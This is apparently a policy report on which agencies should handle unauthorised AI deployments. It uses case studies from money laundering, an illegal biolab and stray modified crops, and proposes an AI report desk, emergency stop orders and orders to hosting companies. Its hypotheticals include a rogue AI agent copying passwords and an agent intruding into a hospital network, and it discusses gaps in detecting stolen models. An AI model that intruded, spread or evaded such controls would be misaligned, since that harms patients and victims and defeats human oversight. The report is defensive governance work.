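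The ministry gave personal reasons for the resignation, according to PYMNTS's *Backlog Forces Resignation of Germany's Anti-Money Laundering Head*.

It is hard to say how much crime went unpunished as a result. The unit selected only 58,288 of the reports, about a fifth, for deeper analysis, and the government refused to explain how the unit chose them. The unit saw no reason to think the backlog had weakened the fight against money laundering, but it had an obvious interest in that conclusion. In January 2023 the ministry still considered it too early to tell.

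The figures on tips from foreign governments are more damaging. Between January 2020 and November 2022 the unit received 4,709 tips and forwarded 837 to German law enforcement. It took more than 30 days to forward 721 of those, or 86%, which is long enough for criminal money to cross several borders. Prosecutors also investigated unnamed staff over eight earlier cases that the unit had allegedly failed to hand over, according to a Bundestag document. That investigation was still open in April 2023.

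Urgent cases, where a bank was holding a payment, did much better. From January to September 2022 the unit forwarded only five after the three-day limit. The deadline alone does not explain the difference, because urgent cases went through a separate, faster process, but it gave managers a reason to create that process. The deadline may also have lengthened the queue for other cases, since the unit named a sharp rise in urgent cases as one of the pressures on its staff.

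The finance ministry had noticed nothing unusual in the unit's figures, and its powers were limited. International and EU rules protect the unit's independence, so the ministry may check whether its analysis is lawful but not whether it is sensible. This is a good rule for individual cases because it helps prevent a minister from suppressing a report about a friend. But a ministry can track the number of unopened files without influencing how analysts handle them.

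After the disclosure the ministry demanded daily progress reports, and by March 2023 the customs service had lent 236 people to help clear the backlog. They received two and a half to four and a half days of training. The ministry also told the unit to move every report that passed its filter into processing on the same day. A 2022 plan would have put the unit and a new investigative office under one federal authority, according to *Neue Behörden alte Probleme*. But the unit was still part of customs in June 2026, when *Mehr Gerechtigkeit durch die Stärkung der Zollverwaltung* proposed another reorganisation of the service.

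Merging the unit with the police might not have prevented the backlog, because the reports got stuck inside the unit, between the filter and the analysts.

### Britain's combined watcher and prosecutor

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handles both detection and enforcement when a firm offers financial services without permission. This offence carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The FCA keeps the register of authorised firms, so its staff can check a suspicious website against it in minutes. They also take complaints from the public and search the internet for likely scams.

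The FCA can name a firm on its public Warning List without going to court, even if it does not know who runs the firm. It can ask a court to freeze assets, stop the business or order repayment, and it can bring criminal prosecutions itself. It published more than 2,200 warnings about unauthorised firms and individuals in 2024.

One prosecution shows the benefit of keeping these tasks together. The FCA refused to register a company that ran cryptocurrency cash machines, and later prosecuted its owner for continuing the business. In February 2025 a court sentenced him to four years in prison for this and related offences. The FCA already knew that the machines were illegal because it had refused the application itself.

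The FCA prosecutes only a small fraction of the firms it warns about. Many of these firms operate from abroad, and a fraudster can reopen under another name the next day. A warning mainly protects people who check the FCA's list before they pay, so it would do little to stop someone secretly running a stolen AI model, who has no customers to warn.

### Five elements of a working hand-over

Separate agencies can work together if the law provides five things: a trigger that makes reporting mandatory, a single recipient, a deadline, permission to share information, and feedback to the sender. The German unit had the first two throughout the backlog. It lacked a firm deadline for most reports, and senders could not easily tell when a report had led to no action.

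Reasonable suspicion should be enough to trigger a report, as it is for banks. American state laws on AI incidents mostly require a report only after an injury, when it is of little use for prevention. The German experience suggests adding examples of what not to report, because otherwise developers will send every odd log entry to protect themselves.

With a single recipient, the sender does not have to work out which agency should handle a case. Such an arrangement might have kept OpenAI's notice to Australia out of a mailbox for public tip-offs. The receiving office does not need to investigate cases itself, but its staff must be able to recognise urgent ones.

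Deadlines have to apply to the office that receives a report as well as to the AI developer that sends it. Prompt reporting achieves little if nobody reads the report for two years. Separate deadlines for opening a report, deciding who should handle it and passing it on would show where it had been held up. Someone outside the receiving office should also see every week how many reports are waiting.

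Permission to share matters because staff who fear breaking confidentiality rules will usually say nothing. Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets investigators send names through FinCEN to thousands of financial institutions. In fiscal year 2025 they made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses. Section 314(b) lets banks share suspicions with each other, though only about 1.4% of suspicious-activity reports mentioned it. An AI regulator could use a system like section 314(a) to ask every large cloud company whether a particular stolen model was running on its servers.

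The evidence that replying to senders helps is the weakest, because few countries have replied consistently enough to measure the effect. EU feedback requirements that take effect in 2027 will test the idea, and Sweden's financial intelligence unit, Finanspolisen, is already adapting its annual report to meet them. For AI reports, the recipient could at a minimum confirm each report on the day it arrives and later tell the sender who took the case. A developer that heard nothing for two days would then know to call.

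With all five in place, a chain of separate agencies can act quickly. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program passes reports of stolen money to FinCEN's foreign counterparts, which ask banks to freeze the money. Victims reported $362.6 million stolen in fiscal year 2025, and the counterparts froze half of it. They returned $95.5 million that year.

### Privacy and cost

Most people in these databases will never know that a bank reported them, because banks are not allowed to warn suspects. The ban also keeps innocent customers from correcting a mistake. Between January 2020 and September 2022, the German unit stored 424,694 reports that it had not classified as risky. Access is a separate concern in the United States, where thousands of officials can search the data without a judge's approval. The Treasury's inspector general examined user access and FinCEN's public privacy notice in *Audit of FinCEN's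 Management of BSA Data* (2026).

Banks and their customers bear most of the expense. The worst value probably comes from a different type of report, which American banks must file automatically when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash. GAO found that investigators looked at only a small percentage of these. The government set the threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. An adjusted threshold, about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut reports by at least 90% every year since 2014. FinCEN now claims $10 billion in savings from deregulation, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities* (2026).

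An AI reporting system could be much smaller if it covered only the few developers of frontier models. Including cloud companies would raise harder privacy questions, because they have far more customers and may hold those customers' private conversations and trade secrets. Legislators could limit the first report to technical traces and the customer's identity, and require a court order for the content. They should also set a deletion date and record every search, since investigators working on other matters would soon want to use a database built to find stolen models.

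## Naming an owner for cases outside every mandate: unlicensed laboratories and stray modified crops

Even a good reporting system fails when a case falls outside every agency's mandate. Each agency that hears about such a residual case says, correctly, that the case is not its responsibility. An AI agent that copies a company's passwords without hurting anyone could create a residual case, since its actions may fall outside incident-reporting, consumer-protection and computer-crime law. One remedy is a default owner, a body that must take a case until another accepts it. Not having one proved expensive for the city of Reedley, California, in 2023.

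### The garden hose in Reedley

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, who enforces the building code in Reedley, a farming town of 26,000 people, saw a garden hose sticking out of a hole in a warehouse wall. The building had supposedly been empty for more than a decade. Inside she found people in lab coats, about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some with labels such as "HIV". The fullest account of what followed is *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Congress created the committee to examine competition with the party, and the laboratory's owner, Jia Bei Zhu, is a Chinese citizen.

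Harper alerted Fresno County and the FBI. About two months later, the FBI said it had closed its investigation because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction in the building. When Harper returned with other officials, most of the rooms were padlocked, so the city obtained a warrant and inspected the warehouse on 16 March 2023.

| Body | Relevant responsibility | What it did |
|---|---|---|
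| City of Reedley | Building and fire safety | Found the laboratory, inspected it under a warrant and paid for much of the clean-up |
| FBI | Federal crimes, including biological weapons | Closed its investigation after about two months |
| Fresno County | Public health | Inspected on 21 April |
| California Department of Public Health | Medical waste and some laboratory licences | Inspected on 1 and 2 May |
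| Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) | The most dangerous pathogens, and imports of infectious material | Visited from 2 to 4 May and read the labels, but tested nothing |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Medical devices, including test kits | Led the investigation that ended in Zhu's arrest in October |

Local officials say the CDC at first refused to speak to them and hung up on them several times. It sent a team only after the local congressman, Jim Costa, intervened. The team relied on labels to list at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including HIV and tuberculosis. Many vials had coded labels or none, and the CDC would not test even a random sample, although local officials offered to pay.

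In July the local authorities destroyed the biological material under a court order. While doing so, they reported finding a freezer labelled "Ebola" and emailed the CDC that afternoon. By the time the CDC replied the next morning, the local authorities had destroyed the freezer's contents. No photograph of the label was available, and nobody can now establish what the freezer held.

Inspecting and clearing the Reedley laboratory took 76 days and involved 14 agencies, according to KVPR's *Few cities join Fresno County ordinance to regulate biolabs* (2026). Reedley's taxpayers paid more than $310,000, or about $12 per resident. The committee thought the danger to the town could not be known without tests, but that the pathogens named on the labels, apart from Ebola, did not fit a weapons programme.

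### Why no federal inspector came earlier

Federal inspectors had no routine reason to visit the warehouse. The CDC's inspection programme covers "select agents", which are listed pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. A separate federal policy on dangerous research covered 15 listed agents and applied only where there was federal funding. Zhu's company had no federal grant, and nobody had shown that it held a select agent.

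The CDC also issues permits for importing infectious material, but it learns about an importer mainly when the importer applies. The company had not registered with California as a producer of medical waste either. All these controls begin when a company applies for a permit, receives a grant or registers, so a company that did none of these could avoid inspection.

American laboratories had supplied many of the pathogens. The House Select Committee on the CCP points out that federal law requires identification from anyone buying medicine that contains pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine. It had no such requirement for buyers of pathogens outside the select-agent list.

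### Whether the CDC could have tested the vials

The CDC disputes the committee's criticism. One of its officials told Newsweek that the agency had responded to local requests and had no authority to investigate the building or seize samples on its own. A committee spokesperson replied that the city's request and a court order gave the CDC all the authority it needed.

The CDC's argument is a good reason not to enter a laboratory by force, but the city was already inside with a warrant and wanted help, so the CDC did not have to seize anything. According to local officials, a CDC employee later told them that the agency could not legally test a sample unless its label named a select agent. The committee found no law to support this and noted that the CDC had tested unlabelled powder during the 2001 anthrax attacks.

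The CDC gave a different reason in an email at the time. It said it saw no urgent need for tests because most of the material it could identify was neither under its authority nor a serious threat to public health. That was a defensible reason not to test the labelled vials, if the labels were accurate, but a poor one for leaving thousands of others unidentified just before the city had to destroy them. The committee relied on local officials for its account of the telephone calls, but the email supports its main complaint.

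The CDC also did not put the city in touch with anyone else, though the committee names a federal biodefence laboratory in Maryland that might have helped. A duty to refer the case would have been useful even if the CDC was right about the limits of its powers.

### Convictions for fraud and a second laboratory

Inspectors had visited Zhu's earlier premises in Fresno in 2022, before Harper saw the hose. The Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted in scheme* (2026) reports that a customer's lawsuit led to the court-ordered inspection. KTNV's *Man with ties to Las Vegas biolab found guilty* reports that inspectors found refrigerators with pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers. Prosecutors say Zhu then moved the business to Reedley and renamed it to escape the lawsuit.

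In May 2026 a jury convicted Zhu of wire fraud, conspiracy, distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and lying to the FDA. He had sold $3.8 million worth of faulty Covid tests. None of the counts concerned keeping pathogens. The court has still not sentenced him. ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026) reports a postponement in August to allow a motion for a new trial, and KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026) reports another in October. State officials went to the warehouse to remove the last materials on 9 November, almost four years after Harper first went in (KMJ, *Remaining Materials Inside Illegal Reedley Bio Lab To Be Destroyed Today*, 2026).

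Authorities learned of a second suspected laboratory while Zhu was in jail awaiting trial. Spears's *Police source describes falling 'deathly ill' after entering garage* reports that a house cleaner told the FBI on 9 January 2026 about a garage at a Las Vegas house that police linked to Zhu. She and a colleague had fallen ill after entering it in April 2025. Police searched the house on 31 January, and this time the FBI tested the samples. KTNV's *Inside the Las Vegas biolab* reports that most of the material was components for diagnostic tests. The FBI also found old influenza samples but no sign of a continuing threat to the public.

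The Las Vegas search came 22 days after the cleaner's tip, whereas the March inspection in Reedley came about three months after Harper's first visit. KVPR's contrast between a single day in Las Vegas and months in Reedley counts the Las Vegas response from the search warrant. Fresno County officials attribute much of the difference to the help Las Vegas received from state and federal agencies. Zhu was already notorious by then, which probably helped too. The federal government could evidently test unidentified samples once one of its agencies treated the case as its own.

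Prosecutors in Las Vegas also had to use laws written for other problems. They charged the property manager with illegal gun possession and improper disposal of hydrochloric acid. When KTNV published *Federal charges for property manager connected to Las Vegas illegal biolab dropped*, the court had dismissed the federal gun charges and only the county's waste case remained.

### Three regulators for modified crops

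The United States has divided oversight of genetically modified crops among three agencies since 1986. The Agriculture Department controls field trials of crops that might be plant pests. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) registers pesticides, including those that modified plants produce, and the FDA oversees food safety, mainly through voluntary consultations with developers.

GAO, Congress's auditor, examined cases in which modified crops had escaped this control in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008). It counted six known unauthorised releases into the food or feed supply, or into crops meant for it. All six had occurred since 2000 and involved corn or rice, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *U.S. watchdogs call for tighter GMO oversight* (2009). GAO found no evidence of harm to human health, but such releases had caused financial losses.

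Developers themselves had reported most of the six known releases, according to elEconomista. The Agriculture Department could not afford to inspect every site, and the EPA had not made inspections a priority. The count therefore includes only releases that someone noticed and disclosed, and the auditors thought others might have gone undetected.

The largest gap in monitoring came after a crop reached the market, because the three agencies had no joint programme for following its spread and effects. ISAAA's *US GAO Report on Regulatory Process for GE Crops* (2008) lists the auditors' recommendations:

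- the FDA should publish its early food-safety assessments, which it agreed to do;
- the FDA and the Agriculture Department should agree to share information about traits that could cause health concerns;
- all three agencies should develop a monitoring strategy based on risk.

BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, called new monitoring unnecessary and a poor use of limited public money, because two decades of use had produced no evidence of health problems. That is a reasonable argument against testing every approved crop, but a weaker one against testing for unapproved crops, which can close export markets to farmers even if the crops are safe to eat.

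### Wheat in an Oregon field

In 2013, an Oregon farmer sprayed a fallow field with the weedkiller glyphosate and noticed that some wheat plants survived. Scientists at Oregon State University found that the plants were genetically modified and alerted the US Agriculture Department, which identified them as a variety that the seed company Monsanto had tested until 2005 but never sold. Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases of American wheat. The department closed its investigation in 2014 without establishing how the wheat had reached the field.

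Ownership of the case was much clearer than in Reedley. The department was responsible for field trials of the variety, and a genetic test could link the plants to Monsanto. Detection was the weak point because it depended on a farmer sending samples to a university. Stray modified wheat appeared again in Washington State in 2016 and 2019.

In 2016, the department began requiring a permit for every field trial of modified wheat. Previously, developers could often proceed after notifying it. The change improves the records of where trials take place, but does not oblige anyone to search old fields for surviving plants.

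Newer methods of modification created another gap. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) found that the Agriculture Department had not updated its rules to cover modified crops that contain no DNA from plant pests. If such a crop also produced no pesticide, the EPA would have nothing to register, and the developer could choose not to consult the FDA. The FDA could still act against unsafe food, but none of the three agencies would have to review the crop before planting. The Agriculture Department rewrote its rules in 2020 to base regulation on a plant's traits instead of the method used to make it. In December 2024 a federal court struck down the revision, and the older rules returned.

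### A default owner with a deadline

The city of Reedley became the default owner of the case by accident, because the warehouse was in its downtown and nobody else would take responsibility. A better law would name the owner in advance and require it to secure the evidence, find a body with the right expertise and keep the case until that body accepts it in writing. The owner would not need that expertise itself.

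EU data-protection law already has a version of this arrangement. Companies that operate in several countries normally answer to one lead authority. Under Article 56 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an authority in another country that receives a purely local case must inform the lead authority, which has three weeks to decide whether to take it. If the lead authority declines, the first authority must handle the case.

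The EU AI Act also sets a deadline, giving the AI Office four months to answer a referral, but that is far too long for an emergency. If Harper had approached the FBI, the state health department and the CDC in turn, and each had been given five working days to accept the case or name a better recipient, she would have had all three answers within three weeks. The FBI's answer alone actually took about two months.

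California legislators have proposed a related arrangement for workplace accidents. National Law Review's *Bill to Create Cal/OSHA Criminal Referral Pilot Program Moves out of Committee* (2026) describes a bill that would require state investigators to notify prosecutors in two counties "immediately" of a death or of serious injuries to five or more employees. It would also give the two prosecutors' offices investigative responsibilities during a five-year trial. The bill had passed the Assembly and one Senate committee by late June.

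Federal proposals after Reedley are weaker. The main one, U.S. Congress' *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2025* (2025), would create a federal team as the single point of contact for state and local officials, which would have saved local officials in Reedley many telephone calls. But the team would only have to connect officials with the relevant agency, and the bill sets no deadline for that agency to accept a case.

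The team's duties also centre on "high-containment" laboratories, those suited to work with the more dangerous pathogens. A warehouse with household refrigerators would be unlikely to qualify, though the team could choose to deal with other matters. The Office of Congressman Jim Costa (2026) describes a letter, sent after the Las Vegas search, in which members of Congress asked for an immediate hearing. LegiScan's *Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act of 2026* (2026) lists a Senate version that went to committee on 26 March. Neither version appears to have become law.

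### Powers to inspect places nobody has registered

In January 2024, Fresno County adopted an ordinance that lets county health officials enter private laboratories and requires annual inspections. By February 2026, only five of the county's 15 cities had joined, so a laboratory owner could avoid the ordinance by renting a building in one of the other ten. Nathan Magsig, a county supervisor, told KVPR that this patchwork was a reason for federal regulation.

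California has gone further with fireworks, after an explosion in the town of Esparto killed seven people in July 2025. KPBS's *Gov. Newsom signs Esparto-inspired fireworks bill aiming to close state loopholes* (2026) reports that, from January 2027, local fire officials may inspect fireworks facilities and must do so every 12 months. Companies applying for wholesale, manufacturing or import and export licences must give the state and local governments the address of every storage site. The state fire marshal must also tell local authorities when it approves an application in their area.

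This law grants a power, imposes a duty and provides the information needed to carry out that duty. The head of the main company in the Esparto case had held state licences even though a past conviction barred him from federal ones. The state can now refuse applicants on that ground, but a dealer who hides a warehouse from the state will still not appear on any inspection list.

A general power may work better than a specialised one for hidden sites. Harper had no authority over pathogens and was looking for breaches of the building code, which applies to a warehouse whatever its owner keeps there. *Valadao, Costa, Kiley Reintroduce Bill to Address Gaps in Federal Law*, from the Office of Congressman David Valadao, mentions a separate bill on safety training for officers like her. Training people who already enter many buildings is probably cheaper than creating another inspectorate.

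The federal laboratory bill would require sellers of certain pathogens to check a buyer's photo identification and record the intended use and storage address. This could help investigators trace another operator like Zhu, but the bill adds no inspection powers and leaves out less dangerous pathogens, including many of those named on the Reedley labels.

### Paying the body that acts first

A default owner that has to pay for everything will be tempted not to look. Harper's discovery cost her city more than $310,000, which it would not have spent if she had walked past the hose. The federal bill offers no money to local responders.

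A narrow precedent dates from 1986, when Congress allowed the EPA to reimburse local governments up to $25,000 per incident for emergency responses to hazardous substances. That would have covered about 8% of Reedley's bill. A more useful fund would pay the responder within weeks and then try to recover the money from whoever caused the problem. Recovery will often fail, particularly if the owner is abroad or bankrupt, so the fund would need its own budget.

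### The case against broad residual powers

A lawyer who represents employers objected to the California workplace bill, testifying that local prosecutors lack expertise in workplace safety and that early referrals would slow investigations, because employers facing possible criminal charges would hesitate to cooperate. A default owner could likewise mishandle an unfamiliar case or frighten away the people who understand it. This is a good reason to let it call in experts at once, and to separate its request for help from any decision to prosecute.

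Other agencies may also start sending the default owner every difficult or unpopular case, much as theorists of overlapping mandates expect regulators to leave work to one another. The default owner should therefore publish how many referrals each agency refuses and why. If one agency keeps refusing the same kind of case, the legislature can change its mandate.

Broad powers are also easier to abuse, or to suspect of abuse, as the Commerce Department found with its order against Anthropic. If an AI regulator could inspect any company or stop any program "in the public interest", a hostile minister could easily misuse that power. The regulator might also lose in court where a clear and limited power would have survived.

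A legislature can reduce this danger by giving the default owner a wide duty but narrow powers. The owner would have to accept any case, but without a court's approval it could only preserve evidence, demand basic facts and order a short pause. Reedley used warrants to enter and clear its warehouse, but it could not make anyone with a suitable laboratory test the vials before it had to destroy them.

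## Writing and testing an allocation for AI

An agency can only take a case that somebody has told it about. Evidence of an unauthorised AI deployment can come from at least five sources, and each misses cases that another might catch.

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses | Who may hold it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' logs and incident reports | Which model acted, when and on whose instructions | Runs that nobody checks, and a stolen copy once it has left the company | The developer, and a regulator with a right to reports or records | Good logs, patchy checking and narrow reporting laws |
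| Cloud companies' customer checks | Who rents the computers and who pays | Usually, which model the customer runs | The cloud company, and investigators with legal authority | Common for billing, new as a tool of AI control |
| Chip location and remote-access records | Where restricted chips are and which companies use them on a large scale | Small-scale use, and its purpose | Chip suppliers, data centres and export-control officials | A new American rule on access; location checks are less developed |
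| Whistleblowers | In-house models and warnings that managers ignored | Companies where nobody dares to speak | A regulator with a confidential channel | A channel in the EU and legal protection in California |
| Foreign partners | Servers, victims and suspects abroad | Whatever a partner prefers to keep secret | Police and intelligence agencies, often with limits on sharing | Well established for cybercrime, new for AI |

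Developers' reports are the most informative, provided that the law requires the right ones. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democrat Lori Trahan, would require a report whenever someone steals a frontier model's weights or its developer loses control of it, even if nobody gets hurt. The developer would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that this had happened. The bill would cover the Hugging Face break-in, which California's and New York's laws would probably miss. Large developers would also have to publish how they identify such incidents, but the bill sets no deadline for checking logs.

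Outside evaluators who work inside a company could be another source of information. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praises Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting them but complains that neither gives them the same access as an employee. The FRONTIER Act would also license independent verifiers, who would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk.

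Cloud companies hold private data, so the law restricts what they can pass on. In the United States they may volunteer customer records to the government in an emergency involving a risk of death or serious injury, but otherwise investigators generally need a subpoena, court order or warrant. Governments have also begun to cooperate on AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, welcomes White House steps towards an incident hotline with China.

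### The American rule on remote access to chips

Customer records became more useful on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. American export controls already kept the best chips from Chinese companies, but it was less clear whether those companies could rent the same chips in a third country.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains the new test. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company from China or another listed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together. The rule can also apply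 to chips that a data centre installed years ago if it starts renting them to such a company.

Suppliers must ask foreign data centres who their customers are. If a data centre cannot or will not answer, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping anything. Data centres that already provide this much access have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

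These records are a starting point for tracing a stolen model. But the companies keep them, so BIS would normally see them only when it asks or when someone applies for a licence. The checks establish who owns the customer but provide little information about which model the customer runs. The threshold also suits training large models much better than running one copy, which needs far less computing power.

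A court might also strike the rule down, because the doubts about treating remote use of a model as an export apply to rented computing power too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS supported a bill to extend its authority. BIS also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, which the paper interprets as a sign of disagreement between agencies. An allocation can use these records but should not depend on them.

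### Six rules for a model allocation

Suppose Congress put the following rules into one statute. They are an illustration, and the hours in them are guesses that officials would have to test before anyone made them law.

1. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs one desk for AI reports, day and night. It confirms each report within an hour and sends it to a lead agency within four.
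2. A developer reports within 24 hours of reasonably suspecting that its model has run, spread or entered a system without permission, and sends a fuller account within 72 hours. It checks the log of every agent run with access to outside networks within seven days of the run's end.
3. The statute names a lead agency for each kind of case.
4. The desk is the default owner. It keeps a case until the lead agency accepts it in writing, within four hours if the case is urgent and five working days if it is not.
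5. The desk or a lead agency may order a pause of two hours. A senior official may extend the pause to 72 hours in total, and only a judge may extend it further.
6. If nobody can identify the operator, a judge may order the company hosting the model to preserve the evidence and disconnect the server.

| Case | Lead agency | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiled launch | A Commerce Department office that keeps a register of developers and models | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) identifies the model |
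| Forbidden supply | BIS | CAISI provides a technical finding |
| Stolen copy | FBI | Cloud companies, intelligence agencies and foreign police |
| Intruding agent | CISA until the agent stops, then the FBI | The developer and CAISI |
| Anything else | The desk, until another body accepts the case | Whichever experts the desk calls in |

CISA is a reasonable place for the desk because victims of an intrusion may already know whom to call there. CISA knows less about AI models than CAISI does, so the desk would need a CAISI analyst on call. The FRONTIER Act would instead send reports to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would probably know more about developers than about hospitals.

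The seven-day check matters more than the reporting deadline when the developer has not noticed anything, as in the Australian Medicare breach. Developers could automate most of the checking and have staff read only the suspicious runs.

### An emergency stop order and its review

The FRONTIER Act contains a detailed stop power, which shows how much depends on the review. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure would work like this:

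- The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, if necessary before anyone has finished a technical assessment. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
- The order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts for up to 45 days.
- The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request.
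- The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, which the Secretary can renew and the developer can challenge in a federal court in Washington.

Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chooses, would conduct the hearing. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted 19 days, so a similar episode under this bill could end without any independent review. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse, the developer might never get ordinary court review of it.

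The bill also sets a very high threshold, since a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An agent stealing passwords would seldom qualify. This limit is sensible for an order that can last for months, but it leaves no power to order a stop in smaller, more common emergencies.

A short order can have a lower threshold. In the model allocation, an official would need reasonable grounds to believe that a deployment lacks permission and that serious harm could occur during a normal investigation. The official would give written reasons within 24 hours, CAISI would provide a technical opinion within 48, and a duty judge would hear both sides before the 72 hours ran out. The government would have to prove its case, and the order would lapse without a ruling in its favour.

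The FRONTIER Act's provision for targeted orders is worth copying unchanged. It would let the Secretary direct an order at particular users, purposes or channels of access, so one dangerous customer could be cut off without shutting down the model for everyone. An order should also state what the developer must do to get it lifted, as the bill requires.

### Orders to a host when nobody can find the operator

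A regulator must serve a stop order on someone, but the operator of a stolen model will not give an address. Courts have dealt with this problem in cases about botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely.

In April 2011 the US Justice Department sued 13 unnamed people over a botnet called Coreflood. A federal court allowed the government to replace the criminals' control servers with its own, which sent infected American computers a command to stop running the malicious program. A change to the federal rules of criminal procedure in 2016 made such operations easier. When hackers have damaged computers in five or more judicial districts, one judge can now authorise remote searches of all those computers.

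In 2021, with a court's permission, the FBI removed hackers' access tools from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States. It did this before it had told all the owners, and it did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in. In another operation, which ended in January 2025, it deleted the PlugX spying program from about 4,258 American computers, using a method that French police and the security company Sekoia had found to make the program delete itself.

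These cases show that a judge will act against an unidentified operator and will let officials change software on computers whose owners have done nothing wrong. They are a good precedent for a host order, but the owners of infected computers did not want the malicious program, whereas a customer who rents a server may want the model on it and be entitled to run it. Officials had also identified the exact program they were removing, which they may not have done with a model. A host order should therefore require convincing evidence that the model is the stolen one, and let the customer object within a day.

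The order should go to the hosting company, which can disconnect its own machine without anyone breaking into it. The company should copy the server's contents first, unless the model is causing harm at that moment. The company should also be safe from lawsuits for obeying the order.

The main weakness of the precedents is that they were slow. The PlugX operation required nine warrants over about four months. A judge on night duty could sign a single host order in an hour or two, but Congress would have to provide for such a judge.

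### A launch in breach of an order

On a Friday evening, BIS orders a developer not to supply its new model to customers in one country without a licence. At 9 am on Saturday, a rival tells the desk that a reseller in that country is still offering the model.

The desk officer verifies the report by 10 am and calls the BIS duty officer, who accepts the case at 11. At noon BIS demands that the developer hand over its customer records by 6 pm. Meanwhile a CAISI tester confirms that the reseller is offering the restricted model and not an older one. The records show that the developer cut off its direct customers but forgot the reseller. At 7 pm the duty officer orders a pause on the reseller's account. The developer complies by 8 pm, 11 hours after the tip, and nobody else loses access. The head of BIS extends the pause before it expires at 9 pm, and a judge has until 7 pm on Tuesday to review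 it.

This case might never start, because BIS can impose a licence requirement by private letter and the rival might not know there was an order to breach. The desk would need a confidential list of current orders, and BIS would have to publish at least the fact that an order exists whenever secrecy was unnecessary.

Enforcement could stall again in court, where the developer might argue that remote use is not an export. A judge could keep the pause in place for a few days while hearing arguments. But even a well-organised desk could not resolve the doubt about its legal power, and Congress would have to settle whether that power covers remote use.

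### A stolen copy on rented servers abroad

Now suppose that a developer discovers that someone has copied its model's weights. The hours count from its report to the desk.

| Hour | Person responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's head of security | Reports the theft and supplies technical details that could identify the model |
| 1 | Desk officer | Passes the case to the FBI |
| 2 | FBI duty agent | Accepts it and appoints a case agent |
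| 6 | FBI case agent | Asks large cloud companies and foreign police contacts to look for a match |
| 30 | Compliance manager at a foreign hosting company | Tells the local police about a probable match |
| 31 | Local police contact | Has the company preserve the server's data |
| 54 | Local judge | Approves copying the data and disconnecting the server |
| 56 | Hosting company's engineer | Disconnects it |

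Fifty-six hours is optimistic. The longest wait may come after hour 6, because hosts have no agreed way to recognise a particular model without looking at customers' private data. CAISI and the cloud companies would have to develop a method before a theft and test how often it identified the wrong customer.

Foreign law causes the next delay. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, must keep a contact point open at all hours and can ask one another to preserve data for at least 60 days. But preserving data does not shut down a server, and the local judge may have no power to order a shutdown. The EU's regulation on electronic evidence gives service providers eight hours to answer another member state's emergency order for data, but it does not cover shutdowns either.

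If the host country's government took part in the theft, the case probably can't go any further. American officials could try sanctions, diplomacy or controls on the supply of chips, but none of these works within hours. The FRONTIER Act would not help much either, because its emergency orders bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act together with them. That excludes the thief, who acts against the developer, and the hosting company, which has no part in the developer's work.

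Even a successful disconnection proves only that one copy has stopped, so the FBI should keep the case open and periodically repeat its request to cloud companies.

### An agent inside a hospital network

If an AI agent enters a hospital's computers early on a Sunday, the hospital has to weigh the damage the agent might do against the danger of turning off equipment that patients need.

| Time | Person responsible | Action |
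|---|---|---|
| 2.10 am | The hospital's night IT manager | Sees an unknown account opening hundreds of patient files and calls the desk |
| 2.25 am | CISA incident handler | Takes the lead |
| 2.40 am | The senior doctor on duty | Agrees to cut the records system off from the internet, but keeps monitors and drug pumps running |
| 3.00 am | CISA incident handler | Sends the agent's traces to every registered developer, with two hours to answer |
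| 4.30 am | A developer's on-call engineer | Recognises a test agent and stops it |
| 5.00 am | CISA incident handler | Confirms that the activity has ended |
| 9.00 am | FBI case agent | Takes over the investigation |

The agent stops 2 hours and 20 minutes after the call. If no developer recognises the agent, CISA asks a judge at 5 am for an order to the company hosting the server the agent is working from. If the judge signs at 6.30 and the host acts promptly, the agent loses its connection at about 7 am. If the server is abroad, the hospital may have to wait days, as in the theft case, and rely on its own defences meanwhile.

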